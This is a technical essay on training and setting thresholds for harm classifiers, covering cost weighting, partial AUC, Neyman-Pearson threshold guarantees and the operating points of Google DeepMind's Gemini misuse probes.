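An example with two features shows what happens when a classifier ranks messages in the wrong order. Suppose a service receives four equally common types of message, where x₁ counts mentions of weapons and x₂ counts insults. One mention of a weapon is nearly always innocent, but two usually mean a threat. One insult is more suspicious than one mention of a weapon, but two insults are less suspicious than two mentions.

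| Type | x₁, x₂ | True probability of harm | Log-loss fit | Cost-weighted fit for c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.02 | 0.079 | 0.062 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| C | 2, 0 | 0.90 | 0.871 | 0.756 |
| D | 0, 2 | 0.60 | 0.629 | 0.741 |

The last two columns are logistic regressions fitted with unlimited data, with the cost-weighted scores converted back to probabilities. No linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can rank both pairs correctly, because ranking B above A requires w₂ to be larger than w₁, and ranking C above D requires w₁ to be larger than w₂. Both regressions rank C and D correctly but not A and B.

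At c = 0.05, a false positive has a loss of 0.05 and a miss has a loss of 0.95. For type A, the average loss per message is 0.019 if the message is let through and 0.049 if it is flagged. For type B, the average loss is 0.095 if the message is let through and 0.045 if it is flagged. The best policy is therefore to flag everything except type A.

| Rule | Types flagged | Average cost at c = 0.05 |
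|---|---|---|
| Log-loss fit, plug-in rule | A, C, D | 0.042 |
| Log-loss fit, re-thresholded | all | 0.030 |
| Cost-weighted logistic regression | all | 0.030 |
| x₁ + 1.5·x₂ above 1.2 | B, C, D | 0.022 |

The plug-in rule gets both low-risk types wrong. Re-thresholding reduces the cost by 30%, but it can't catch B without also flagging A. Cost weighting brings the scores of A and B closer together but doesn't change their order, so it leads to the same decisions. The last rule gives insults more weight than weapons and reduces the cost by another 25%. Only training that takes the threshold into account would produce this rule.

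A team with a high threshold could not use that rule's score, x₁ + 1.5·x₂. At c = 0.75, only type C should be flagged, and the log-loss fit flags exactly that type, with an average cost of 0.064. The rule's score ranks D above C, so its best options are to flag both or neither, and each has an average cost of 0.101. In this example, a platform that sends posts to review at a low threshold and removes them at a high one would need two linear scores.

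The team could also correct the scores with a lookup table. The log-loss model gives each type a different score, so the table could replace 0.079 with the observed 0.02 and 0.041 with 0.10, which would reduce the cost at c = 0.05 to 0.022. Isotonic regression, a popular way to recalibrate scores, could not make this correction because it never reverses their order. It would give A and B their joint average of 0.06, so the classifier would flag both. Adding x₁² as a third feature would be better still, because the logistic regression could then reproduce all four probabilities and work at every threshold.

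### When messages with the same score differ in risk

A lookup table works in the example only because each score belongs to one type. A real classifier often gives the same score to messages with different risks, and no rule that uses only the score can tell those messages apart. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) separates the loss from this problem from the loss due to miscalibration.

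Let m be the share of messages at a given score that are harmful. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the best way to use the score alone is to replace it with m and then apply c. A single well-chosen threshold on the original score does equally well if m never falls as the score rises. But if m falls somewhere, as it does between types B and A, this recalibration can do better than any single threshold.

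The cost that remains comes from the spread of true risks within a score. With costs again scaled to c and 1 − c, and V as the variance of these risks, treating these messages alike costs at most

½·(√(V + (m − c)²) − |m − c|)

per message. The bound is largest when m equals c, where the extra cost lies between V and ½√V. Suppose c is 0.05 and half of the messages at some score have a risk of 0.01 and half a risk of 0.09. Then m is 0.05 and V is 0.0016. Flagging all of them costs 0.0475 per message, and flagging only the riskier half would cost 0.0275. The difference, 0.02, is exactly the upper bound. If the risks were 0.21 and 0.29 instead, V would be the same, but every message would deserve a flag and the spread would cost nothing.

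Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate speech, using six pretrained models, 14 datasets, and costs that implied 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of how much miscalibration worsened decisions predicted how much isotonic regression would help (r² = 0.88). Standard measures of calibration error predicted this very poorly, because a badly calibrated model can still put every message on the right side of the threshold c. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression.

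Methods that used the models' internal features gained more. One retrained the last layer, and another, stacking, trained decision trees on the features and the original score. The estimated loss from giving the same score to cases with different risks explained about half of the variation in this extra gain, while AUROC, the Brier score and the calibration errors each explained at most 10%. Stacked boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. These results are good evidence that pretrained hate speech classifiers often need more than a new threshold on new data, but they aren't evidence for threshold-targeted training, because all of these methods are designed to improve the probabilities, with the threshold c applied afterwards.

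### Boosting with and without costs

Moving the threshold after training has a precedent in AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that combines many weak classifiers, each of which concentrates on its predecessors' mistakes. In *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms*, Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues (2016) counted 15 variants proposed since 1997 to account for some errors being more serious than others. In their analysis, only three minimized a coherent loss, applied the correct threshold and kept the more serious error more heavily weighted throughout training. One trains ordinary AdaBoost and moves the threshold afterwards, one reweights the training examples at the start, and one spreads the reweighting over the rounds of training.

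All three still produce distorted probabilities. Nikolaou and colleagues show that AdaBoost in effect multiplies the probability estimates of its weak classifiers, which pushes scores toward 0 and 1 if some of them are accurate and leaves scores near 0.5 if all are weak. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes on held-out data. The curve preserves the ranking of the scores, so any improvement comes from correcting their values.

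Nikolaou and colleagues ran all the variants on 18 datasets with 21 cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. The calibrated versions of the three sound methods performed best. The one that spreads its weights over the rounds ranked first, but it used 100 weak classifiers, while the other two typically stopped at about 40. When all three used the same number, none clearly dominated, though shifting the threshold had the best average rank at 10 of the 11 cost ratios for which they show ranks. That order means little, because the ranks differed about as much when both errors cost the same, and in that case the three methods should coincide.

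Nikolaou and colleagues recommend ordinary AdaBoost with calibration and a shifted threshold, partly because it doesn't need retraining when the relative importance of false positives and false negatives changes. Calibration used a third of the training data, which made the method slightly worse when the two errors mattered equally, but it became worthwhile as their importance diverged. They also balanced the classes in every dataset, so the study provides little evidence about rare harms.

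### Cost weights in long-trained networks

Another doubt about cost weights is that their effect on a neural network may fade as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with weights that ranged from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had mostly disappeared.

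Because these networks can fit every training label, they have no errors to trade off, and they keep lowering the log loss by making all their scores more extreme. Earlier work had proved that the boundary of a linear model then approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the training examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. The networks in the experiment were not linear, but they behaved similarly. For each weighting, the label was decided by a majority vote over networks trained from nine random starting points. On a typical test image, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label. Networks that differed only in their starting point agreed 78% of the time.

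Deleting examples of one class did have a lasting effect, so resampling and weighting are not interchangeable in such networks, although they are equivalent in Elkan's theory. The weights regained some influence with L2 regularization, which penalizes large coefficients, and with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

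*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains formally why importance weights lose their effect as training proceeds. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces log loss with a loss that falls off more slowly for examples the network already classifies correctly. With that loss, weights improved accuracy significantly even in networks that fit all their training data. Stopping training early helped with both losses. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that regularization restores the weights' effect to a degree that depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

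The effect matters less for a typical harm classifier than these experiments might suggest. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, and the models with more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four. Cost weights would still shift the decisions of a classifier trained that briefly, but by an amount that depends on when training stopped, so a team that uses them should also choose the threshold on held-out data.

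### Are large networks misspecified enough for this to matter?

A large network can represent almost any pattern of risk, so conflicts as severe as the one among the four message types are rare. Its ranking errors are more likely to come from too little data. More recent experiments suggest that cost weights can make these errors worse.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained deep networks on chest X-rays, and vision transformers on small photographs. In each experiment, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. They trained some models with these weights in the log loss, and others without weights, adjusting the probabilities afterwards. The table shows the weighted loss on test images, averaged over five runs, where lower is better.

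| Class with extra weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Training without weights did better in every case, even though weighted training was minimizing the loss in the table. This could not happen with unlimited data and a perfect search, because the adjusted network is one of the candidates that weighted training searches: a network can make the later adjustment itself by changing the constants in its last layer. Weighted training must therefore have done worse because of limited data or an imperfect search.

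Autor and colleagues attribute the problem to a weaker incentive to learn. With two classes weighted 99:1, the ideal output is 0.92 for an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for one with a 50% chance. Training therefore gives a network little reward for distinguishing the two images, although the features that distinguish them may also help with other images. They add that weights strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities, so weighting could help where the first stages of learning are very easy. That might apply to harm classifiers, since most traffic is plainly harmless.

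The effect on decisions was smaller than the effect on the loss. The benefit from correct classifications, counted with the same weights, rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for pneumothorax, and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. The experiments used images and tested only class weights, so they do not rule out gains from losses that peak at c.

Noisy labels can be harmless or serious, depending on where the noise falls. If annotators flip a share η of all labels at random, the probability of a harmful label is

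η + (1 − 2η)·p.

The risk estimated from noisy labels rises with the true risk p as long as the flip rate η is below one half, so the ranking stays the same and only the threshold needs to change. With 5% of labels flipped, a true risk of 0.05 appears as 0.095. But the team must choose the threshold on clean labels. Even a certainly harmless message has a 5% chance of being labeled harmful in the noisy data, so a team with c = 0.05 that used those labels would flag practically everything.

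Label noise that is uneven across groups changes how the classifier ranks messages. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of the harmless messages in a dialect they don't know well. Messages in that dialect with a true risk of 0.04 then appear to have a risk of about 0.14, so they rank above messages elsewhere with a true risk of 0.10. Moving the threshold can't correct this ranking, and training for c on the same labels would reproduce the mistake. Label noise also doesn't necessarily make cost weights effective again. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the weights still had little effect because the network memorized the wrong labels.

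Regularization makes a flexible model behave more like a misspecified one. With one feature, an L2 penalty flattens the slope but doesn't change how messages are ranked. With many features, it most strongly shrinks the coefficients that have the least support in the data. The coefficient of a rare but dangerous phrase is one example, and messages with that phrase can end up ranked below safer ones. A strong enough penalty also keeps the network from fitting every training example, so the weights again influence which errors it makes. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that gives the weights their intended effect, but they don't have an answer.

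Threshold-targeted training has the most room to help when the features are frozen. A linear probe on a language model's activations computes a weighted sum, like the scores in the four-type example. If the probe has fewer training examples than activations, it can usually separate the classes perfectly, and overfitting is a bigger concern than misspecification. With far more examples, it can't rank every message correctly, and the loss determines which ones it ranks wrongly. The retrained last layers in the hate speech tests are similar to such probes. They improved on recalibration without targeting any threshold, so it is unclear how much more a targeted loss would have added.

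## How can a classifier be trained to a false-positive budget?

A team with a false-positive budget but no cost ratio knows its limit on the false-positive rate, α, but not which threshold c to train for. One family of methods learns the cost weight that produces this rate. Another ignores costs and compares harmful messages only with the highest-scoring harmless ones. Both have little relevant data when the budget is small, because at α = 0.1% only about one harmless message in 1,000 scores high enough to matter.

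### The budget as a learned cost weight

The team is looking for the classifier that misses the least harm among those that meet the budget:

minimize FNR subject to FPR ≤ α.

Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after the lemma in the previous section. A standard way to solve it is to put a price λ on exceeding the limit, which gives the Lagrangian

FNR + λ·(FPR − α).

Training adjusts the classifier to lower this quantity and adjusts λ to raise it. While the false-positive rate is above α, λ rises, which increases the penalty on false positives. λ falls again once the rate is below α, but never goes below zero.

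For a fixed λ, the term λα is a constant, so the classifier minimizes FNR + λ·FPR. This is the expected cost per message divided by π·C_FN, with

λ = (1 − π)·C_FP / (π·C_FN).

If 0.1% of messages are harmful and training settles at λ = 10, the team is acting as if a miss were about 100 times as bad as a false flag, which makes c about 1%. A false-positive budget therefore implies a cost ratio, but the team learns that ratio only at the end of training because it depends on how well the classifier separates harmful messages from harmless ones.

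Gradient descent can't minimize error rates directly. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2016) replaces each error with the hinge loss, measured from a threshold b that training adjusts along with the score f. Each harmless message adds max(0, 1 + f − b) to the loss. This is at least 1 when the message scores above the threshold, so the average loss on harmless messages is never below the false-positive rate.

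1. Score a batch and compute the average hinge loss on its harmful messages, H₊, and on its harmless messages, H₋.
2. Change f and b slightly to reduce H₊ + λ·H₋.
3. Add a small multiple of H₋ − α to λ, or set λ to zero if the result is negative.

Eban and colleagues derive the procedure for a minimum precision and note that a similar derivation covers a fixed false-positive rate. They show that the procedure converges if both losses are convex, but the losses usually aren't convex for a neural network.

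Limiting the hinge loss can be much stricter than limiting the number of false positives. With 10,000 harmless messages and α = 0.1%, the budget allows ten false positives, and the hinge losses may add up to at most 10. A single harmless message that scores 9 above the threshold uses up that total. The trained classifier may therefore flag far fewer harmless messages than the budget allows, so the team should still choose the final threshold on held-out data. Eban and colleagues mention the ramp loss, a hinge loss with a cap, as an alternative. It limits the influence of such outliers but isn't convex.

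With λ fixed, step 2 trains a support vector machine with cost weights. Eban and colleagues point out that a team could also find the right weight by binary search. The method therefore shares a weakness with cost weights. If a large network fits every training example, H₋ falls to zero and then λ does too, so the budget no longer influences training.

A drawing in the paper shows how the method can improve on re-thresholding. The most accurate straight boundary between two groups of points classifies 90% of them correctly. Moving its threshold until it catches 95% of the positive examples lowers precision to 50%. A boundary at a different angle also catches 95% of the positive examples, but with a precision of about 65%.

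Eban and colleagues trained a network on small photographs in ten classes to maximize the detection rate at 95% precision. It beat a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss by 36.6 percentage points, but beat one trained for the full AUROC by only 1.9 points. At 70% precision, it was 0.2 points worse than the AUROC network. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training the network to rank images, not from targeting a particular operating point. In larger tests, Eban and colleagues maximized the whole area under the precision-recall curve, so those results don't isolate the effect of training for a single operating point. The area rose from 82.2% to 83.3% on ImageNet and from 42% to 48% on a collection of 300 million images at Google.

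### Partial AUC

AUROC compares every harmful message with every harmless one. Partial AUC keeps only the comparisons that matter at low false-positive rates. The one-way version is the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to α:

pAUC(α) = (1/α) · ∫ TPR(u) du, from u = 0 to α.

It is also the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random message from the highest-scoring fraction α of harmless ones. To estimate it from a sample of n harmless messages, one pairs each of the αn highest-scoring ones with every harmful message and finds the fraction of pairs in which the harmful one scores higher.

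*Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2016) gives a small case in which the two measures disagree. The table lists its examples from highest score to lowest, with + for harmful and − for harmless. There are five harmless examples, so with a false-positive limit of 20%, only the highest-scoring harmless example counts.

| Classifier | Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | Partial AUC up to 20% |
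|---|---|---|---|
| First | + − − + + + − − − | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Second | + + − − − − + + − | 0.60 | 0.50 |

One-way partial AUC still averages the detection rate over false-positive rates up to the budget, so it can rank the wrong classifier higher. Suppose the budget is 1%, and classifier A detects 60% of harm at every false-positive rate up to 1%, while B's detection rate climbs steadily from 0 to 80% over the same range. A has the higher partial AUC (0.60 against 0.40), but a team that uses its whole budget would detect more harm with B (80% against 60%).

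Two-way partial AUC adds a minimum detection rate r and counts only the area above it. With r = 60%, A scores zero and B scores more than zero. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) favors this measure, arguing that the area below the minimum is redundant and can reverse a comparison between classifiers. On a sample, the measure compares the highest-scoring share α of harmless messages with the lowest-scoring share 1 − r of harmful ones. *Optimizing Two-way Partial AUC with an End-to-end Framework* (2022) calls these hard negative and hard positive instances.

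To train for partial AUC, a developer replaces each comparison between a harmful and a harmless message with a smooth penalty. A common choice is max(0, 1 − (s₊ − s₋))², where s₊ is the harmful message's score and s₋ is the harmless one's. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so training determines how messages are ranked but not the overall level of their scores. The scores don't estimate probabilities, and the developer has to choose a threshold afterwards. Unlike cost weights, partial AUC concentrates training near the operating point, because it leaves out harmless messages with low scores.

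### Finding the harmless messages that matter

The messages in the top share α change whenever the model changes, and rescoring all the training data at every step would be far too slow. A developer could instead take the top share of each batch, but at α = 0.1% a batch of 256 harmless messages contains on average only 0.26 messages from the top share, and about 77% of batches contain none. Always taking the highest-scoring message in each batch would amount to training for a budget of about 0.4%, four times the intended one.

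The method in *When AUC meets DRO* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022) carries a cutoff for each harmful example from one batch to the next. A harmless example counts only if its penalty against that harmful example is above the cutoff. The cutoff rises if more than a share α of the batch's harmless examples are above it, and falls otherwise. Over many batches, it settles where the share above it is α.

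This removes the simple method's bias, but data is still scarce. At α = 0.1%, most batches of 256 would still contribute nothing, and the rest would produce large, noisy updates. The number of steps in Zhu and colleagues' convergence guarantee grows in proportion to 1/α, so lowering the limit from 30% to 0.1% multiplies the number of steps by 300.

They also propose a soft version that divides each pair's penalty by a temperature and weights the pair by the exponential of the result. A low temperature puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring harmless examples, and a very high one recovers the full AUROC. Every batch contributes something under the soft version, but the developer must find by experiment which temperature corresponds to the budget.

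Many developers do something similar through hard-negative mining, without writing down an objective. They train a classifier, run it on a large pool of harmless examples, add the highest-scoring ones to the training set, and train again. Shi and Chen (2023) prove in *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation* that, for recommender systems, training on pairs of items optimizes one-way partial AUC if the negatives are drawn from those with the highest scores. They advise drawing harder negatives when only the very top of the list counts, which for a harm classifier corresponds to a smaller false-positive budget.

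Mining a large pool finds the high-scoring harmless messages that a training batch rarely contains. A million harmless messages include 1,000 from the top 0.1%, and scoring a message takes less compute than training on it. A developer who instead draws candidates at random and keeps the highest-scoring one needs 693 candidates for an even chance that it comes from the top 0.1%. Mining also changes the mix of the training data, so the retrained classifier's scores overstate or understate the risk in real traffic until the team recalibrates them.

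Label errors are more dangerous here than in ordinary training. Suppose a team treats all its unlabeled traffic as harmless, although one message in 1,000 is harmful. At the strict setting from the first section, the classifier flags about 1,300 messages per million, 800 of them harmful. Training on those 1,300 as hard negatives would mostly teach the classifier to miss harmful messages. Someone has to read the mined examples before training, and the same applies to any partial AUC method with a small α.

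### A threshold that stays within the budget

Whatever training method the team uses, it still has to set a threshold and check the resulting false-positive rate. A measured rate of 0.05% on 10,000 harmless messages means the classifier made five errors. The standard error of that count is about √5, or 45% of the count. The result doesn't establish that the true rate is below 0.1%, since a classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would make five or fewer errors about 7% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the count requires about 100 errors, or about 200,000 harmless messages at this rate.

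The lowest threshold that meets the budget on a sample can exceed it on new traffic. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested such thresholds on 1,000 simulated datasets with a budget of 5%. The true false-positive rate was within the budget only about half the time, and choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better. They propose a rule that keeps the true rate within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the team chooses.

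The rule uses n harmless messages that played no part in training. Sort their scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold. Now let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless messages exceed. The threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below t, which happens when at least k of the n scores are below t. Each score is below t with probability 1 − α, so the number below t follows a binomial distribution and

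P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n−j), summed from j = k to n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j messages out of n. Tong and colleagues take the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ. If some scores are tied, the true probability is the same or lower.

The safest threshold the sample offers is its highest score, k = n. Then only the last term of the sum remains, (1 − α)^n, which is the probability that all n scores are below t. It is at most δ when

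n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 5%, this rule requires at least 59 harmless messages to provide the guarantee for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%, however good the classifier is.

The minimum is a poor target because it makes the threshold so high that most of the budget goes unused. The table applies the formula to a budget of 0.1% with δ = 5%.

| Held-out harmless messages | Most that the threshold may flag | Average true false-positive rate |
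|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% |

With 2,995 messages, the team on average uses only a third of its false-positive budget and misses harm that it would have detected at a lower threshold. When the budget is small, adding harmless test messages can therefore raise the detection rate without any change to the classifier.

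The guarantee assumes that the sample is drawn independently from the traffic the classifier will see. A thousand near-copies of one prompt provide little more information than a single message. Harmful messages mislabeled as benign raise the threshold if they are among the highest-scoring messages in the sample, much as they corrupt hard-negative mining.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, offer a method for medical studies with too few patients to meet the minimum sample size. They assume that the features in each class follow a bell curve, so the scores do too, and compute the threshold from the estimated mean and spread. A budget of 0.1% would put the threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean harmless score. This is risky for a harm classifier because harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, such as crime fiction or nurses' questions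 about overdoses, may make the upper tail much thicker than a bell curve's.

### Tests of partial AUC training

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with cross-entropy, with training for the full AUROC, and with the simple method that takes the top of each batch. The table gives the one-way partial AUC (higher is better) on test images for false-positive rates up to 30%.

| Training objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Melanoma |
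|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.845 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Full AUROC | 0.866 | 0.747 | 0.782 |
| Partial AUC, top of each batch | 0.869 | 0.749 | 0.768 |
| Partial AUC, running cutoff | 0.877 | 0.755 | 0.809 |

The running cutoff did best on all three datasets. On the two CIFAR sets of small photographs, training for the full AUROC achieved about 60% to 65% of the running cutoff's gain over cross-entropy. On the melanoma images, where positive examples are rarest, it achieved about 40% of that gain, but results there varied most between runs. The experiment's 30% false-positive limit is far looser than any budget a busy service could accept, so it doesn't test the effect of the shortage of examples at 0.1%.

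Bougaham and Frénay (2025), in *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications*, have the opposite priority. They tolerate false alarms in order to detect every defect, tumor or fraud. After a warm-up period, their loss compares all the positive examples with only the highest-scoring negative ones. They then set the threshold at the lowest score of any positive training example. The table gives averages over six small datasets, each with fewer than 1,000 examples.

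| Training objective | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Full AUROC | 91.5% | 24.5% |
| One-way partial AUC (Zhu and colleagues) | 88.2% | 8.3% |
| Two-way partial AUC (Zhu and colleagues) | 87.1% | 6.9% |
| Bougaham and Frénay's loss | 92.5% | 20.4% |

The two rows for Zhu and colleagues' methods are the most interesting for a team with a false-positive budget, because these methods detected slightly more than cross-entropy with about a third of the false positives or fewer. Much of the difference in false positives comes from one card-fraud dataset, where cross-entropy flagged 96% of legitimate transactions. Without that dataset, the average false-positive rate is 11.8% for cross-entropy and 5.2% for one-way partial AUC. The comparison also favors methods with more settings to tune, because Bougaham and Frénay report results on the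 same data they used to choose the settings. They tried 225 combinations for their own loss and two for cross-entropy.

The closest of these tests to harm classification is on detecting AI-written text. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) collected tweets, reviews, abstracts, news articles, student essays and stories written by people and by 11 language models, with about 458,000 texts for training. Thorat and Caines trained each of five language models of different sizes as a detector twice, once with cross-entropy and once with Zhu and colleagues' soft loss for two-way partial AUC. A false positive here is a person's text classified as AI-written.

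The choice of loss made little difference on test texts from the same collection. When Thorat and Caines counted only false-positive rates up to 5% and detection rates of at least 50%, partial AUC training made the two smallest models slightly worse and barely changed the next two. It improved the largest, DeBERTa, by just over two points out of 100. Thorat and Caines also tested the detectors on four collections from other researchers, this time counting false-positive rates up to 30% and detection rates of at least 40%. The table gives the two-way partial AUC under these looser limits, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The last two columns average the four outside collections.

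| Model | Own test, cross-entropy | Own test, partial AUC | Unfamiliar, cross-entropy | Unfamiliar, partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 92.0 | 91.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| TinyBERT | 92.2 | 91.9 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| distilRoBERTa | 98.0 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| ModernBERT | 98.4 | 98.4 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| DeBERTa | 96.2 | 98.6 | 21.1 | 30.3 |

Partial AUC training helped four of the five models on unfamiliar text, though all the scores there are low. The comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from concentrating on low false-positive rates, because other things changed along with the loss. The four smaller models had partial AUC training after full cross-entropy training, so they trained for longer, and half of each batch was AI-written. DeBERTa started afresh with the new loss, but its cross-entropy version was unstable and collapsed in the second pass through the data, so Thorat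 and Caines kept the version from the first pass.

Thorat and Caines also simulated deployment by setting thresholds for false-positive rates of 1% and 5% on their own student essays, then applying those thresholds to an outside collection of essays.

| Detector | Budget | Threshold | Detection, own essays | False positives, unfamiliar essays | Detection, unfamiliar essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
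| ModernBERT, cross-entropy | 1% | 0.012 | 96.9% | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| ModernBERT, cross-entropy | 5% | 0.0002 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| DeBERTa, partial AUC | 1% | 0.70 | 96.2% | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| DeBERTa, partial AUC | 5% | 0.099 | 98.6% | 15.6% | 94.6% |

Thorat and Caines take this as evidence for partial AUC training, but the two detectors differ in both model and loss. On the same unfamiliar essays, the two-way partial AUC was 27 for ModernBERT with cross-entropy and 60 for DeBERTa with cross-entropy. Changing the loss raised these scores to 50 and 89, respectively, so both the larger model and the new loss seem to have helped.

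Most of ModernBERT's failure comes from the threshold. A score of 27 means some threshold would have detected more than 40% of the AI-written essays with fewer than 30% false positives, but 0.012 was far from that threshold. A larger calibration sample of the same kind would not have helped, because the original threshold was already based on 12,571 essays by people and about 125 false positives. Even the better detector exceeded its false-positive budget threefold on the new essays. A team that moves a detector to a new group of writers needs harmless examples from that group to set the threshold, regardless of the loss used in training.

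## How do AI developers set operating points for their safety classifiers?

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published detailed accounts of the classifiers they use against misuse. Both companies train with log loss, or a variant that does not involve a threshold, and set the threshold afterwards on held-out data. The intended operating point still affects the final classifier, because both companies use error rates at that point to choose among trained models or combine them.

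### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each is a probe on the activations that Gemini already computes while processing a prompt. Running one takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to prompt a language model to classify the same request. Google has since deployed probes informed by these findings.

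The probes train on ordinary log loss without cost weights. The threshold comes from a separate set of prompts, where it minimizes

5·FNR + 2·FPR on hard negatives + 50·FPR on ordinary prompts.

The hard negatives are harmless cybersecurity questions, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. Kramár and colleagues wanted almost no flags on ordinary prompts but could accept occasional flags on hard negatives. But their list of validation data contains no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 seems to affect only the final test score.

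Kramár and colleagues also use the weights to choose which probe to keep. They trained each architecture from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across ten architectures, but by only 0.3 points for the typical one. Picking the best seed with hindsight would have lowered it by about 2.1 points. The choice of architecture mattered more, with a difference of almost 4 points between the best architecture and a simple linear probe. Because they did not try choosing seeds by log loss, it is unclear how much of the small gain from seed selection comes from the weights.

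They used the operating point more directly in an automated search for probe architectures. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. Each design's score was the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 40 for false positives on very long prompts, 6.7 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity prompts, and 4 for misses. Because only the largest term counts, reducing misses below 10% does not improve the score of a probe that flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts.

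The search began with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of a prompt. That probe had a weighted test error of 3.53%, and the final design had 2.53%. The biggest change was in the miss rate on very long attack prompts, which fell from 88% to 5%. The search therefore mainly fixed a weakness in handling long prompts, and its results are only weak evidence that a better fit near the threshold improves performance. Kramár and colleagues also think that part of the apparent progress came from lucky random seeds.

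### From error-rate weights to costs

Weights on error rates are not costs, because the two rates have different denominators. In the expected-cost formula, the false-negative rate has the weight π·C_FN and the false-positive rate has the weight (1 − π)·C_FP. Leaving out the hard negatives and setting the ratio of these weights to 5:50 gives

C_FN / C_FP = (5/50) · (1 − π)/π.

| Share of traffic that is harmful | False flags as bad as one miss | Implied threshold c |
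|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 0.001 |

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a single miss counts as much as about 100 false flags under these weights, even though the weight on false positives is ten times the weight on misses. In effect, a classifier tuned with these weights flags a prompt when its odds of being harmful are more than ten times the average odds, whatever the average is. A team that always considers a miss as bad as 100 false flags would have to change the weights whenever π, the share of prompts that are harmful, changed.

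The probe's scores are on a different scale because 62% of its 3,175 training prompts are attacks. If the probe were calibrated to that mix, ten times the average odds of an attack would correspond to a score of about 0.94. Developers can avoid this conversion by choosing the threshold from error rates on validation data.

The paper's appendix reports results with an earlier weighting that gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. With 0.1% harmful traffic, a miss then counts as much as about 20 false flags, which puts c near 0.05. Kramár and colleagues judged the resulting miss rates extremely high and changed the weight once. The table gives error rates on short prompts and a weighted test error across all their test sets.

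| Classifier | Weight on misses | Missed attacks | Ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 5 | 8.6% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Selected probe | 1 | 16.7% | 0.21% | 0.88% |
| Attention probe | 5 | 10.0% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe | 1 | 19.5% | 0.08% | 0.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 5 | 8.6% | 0.3% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 1 | 8.6% | 0.25% | 1.32% |

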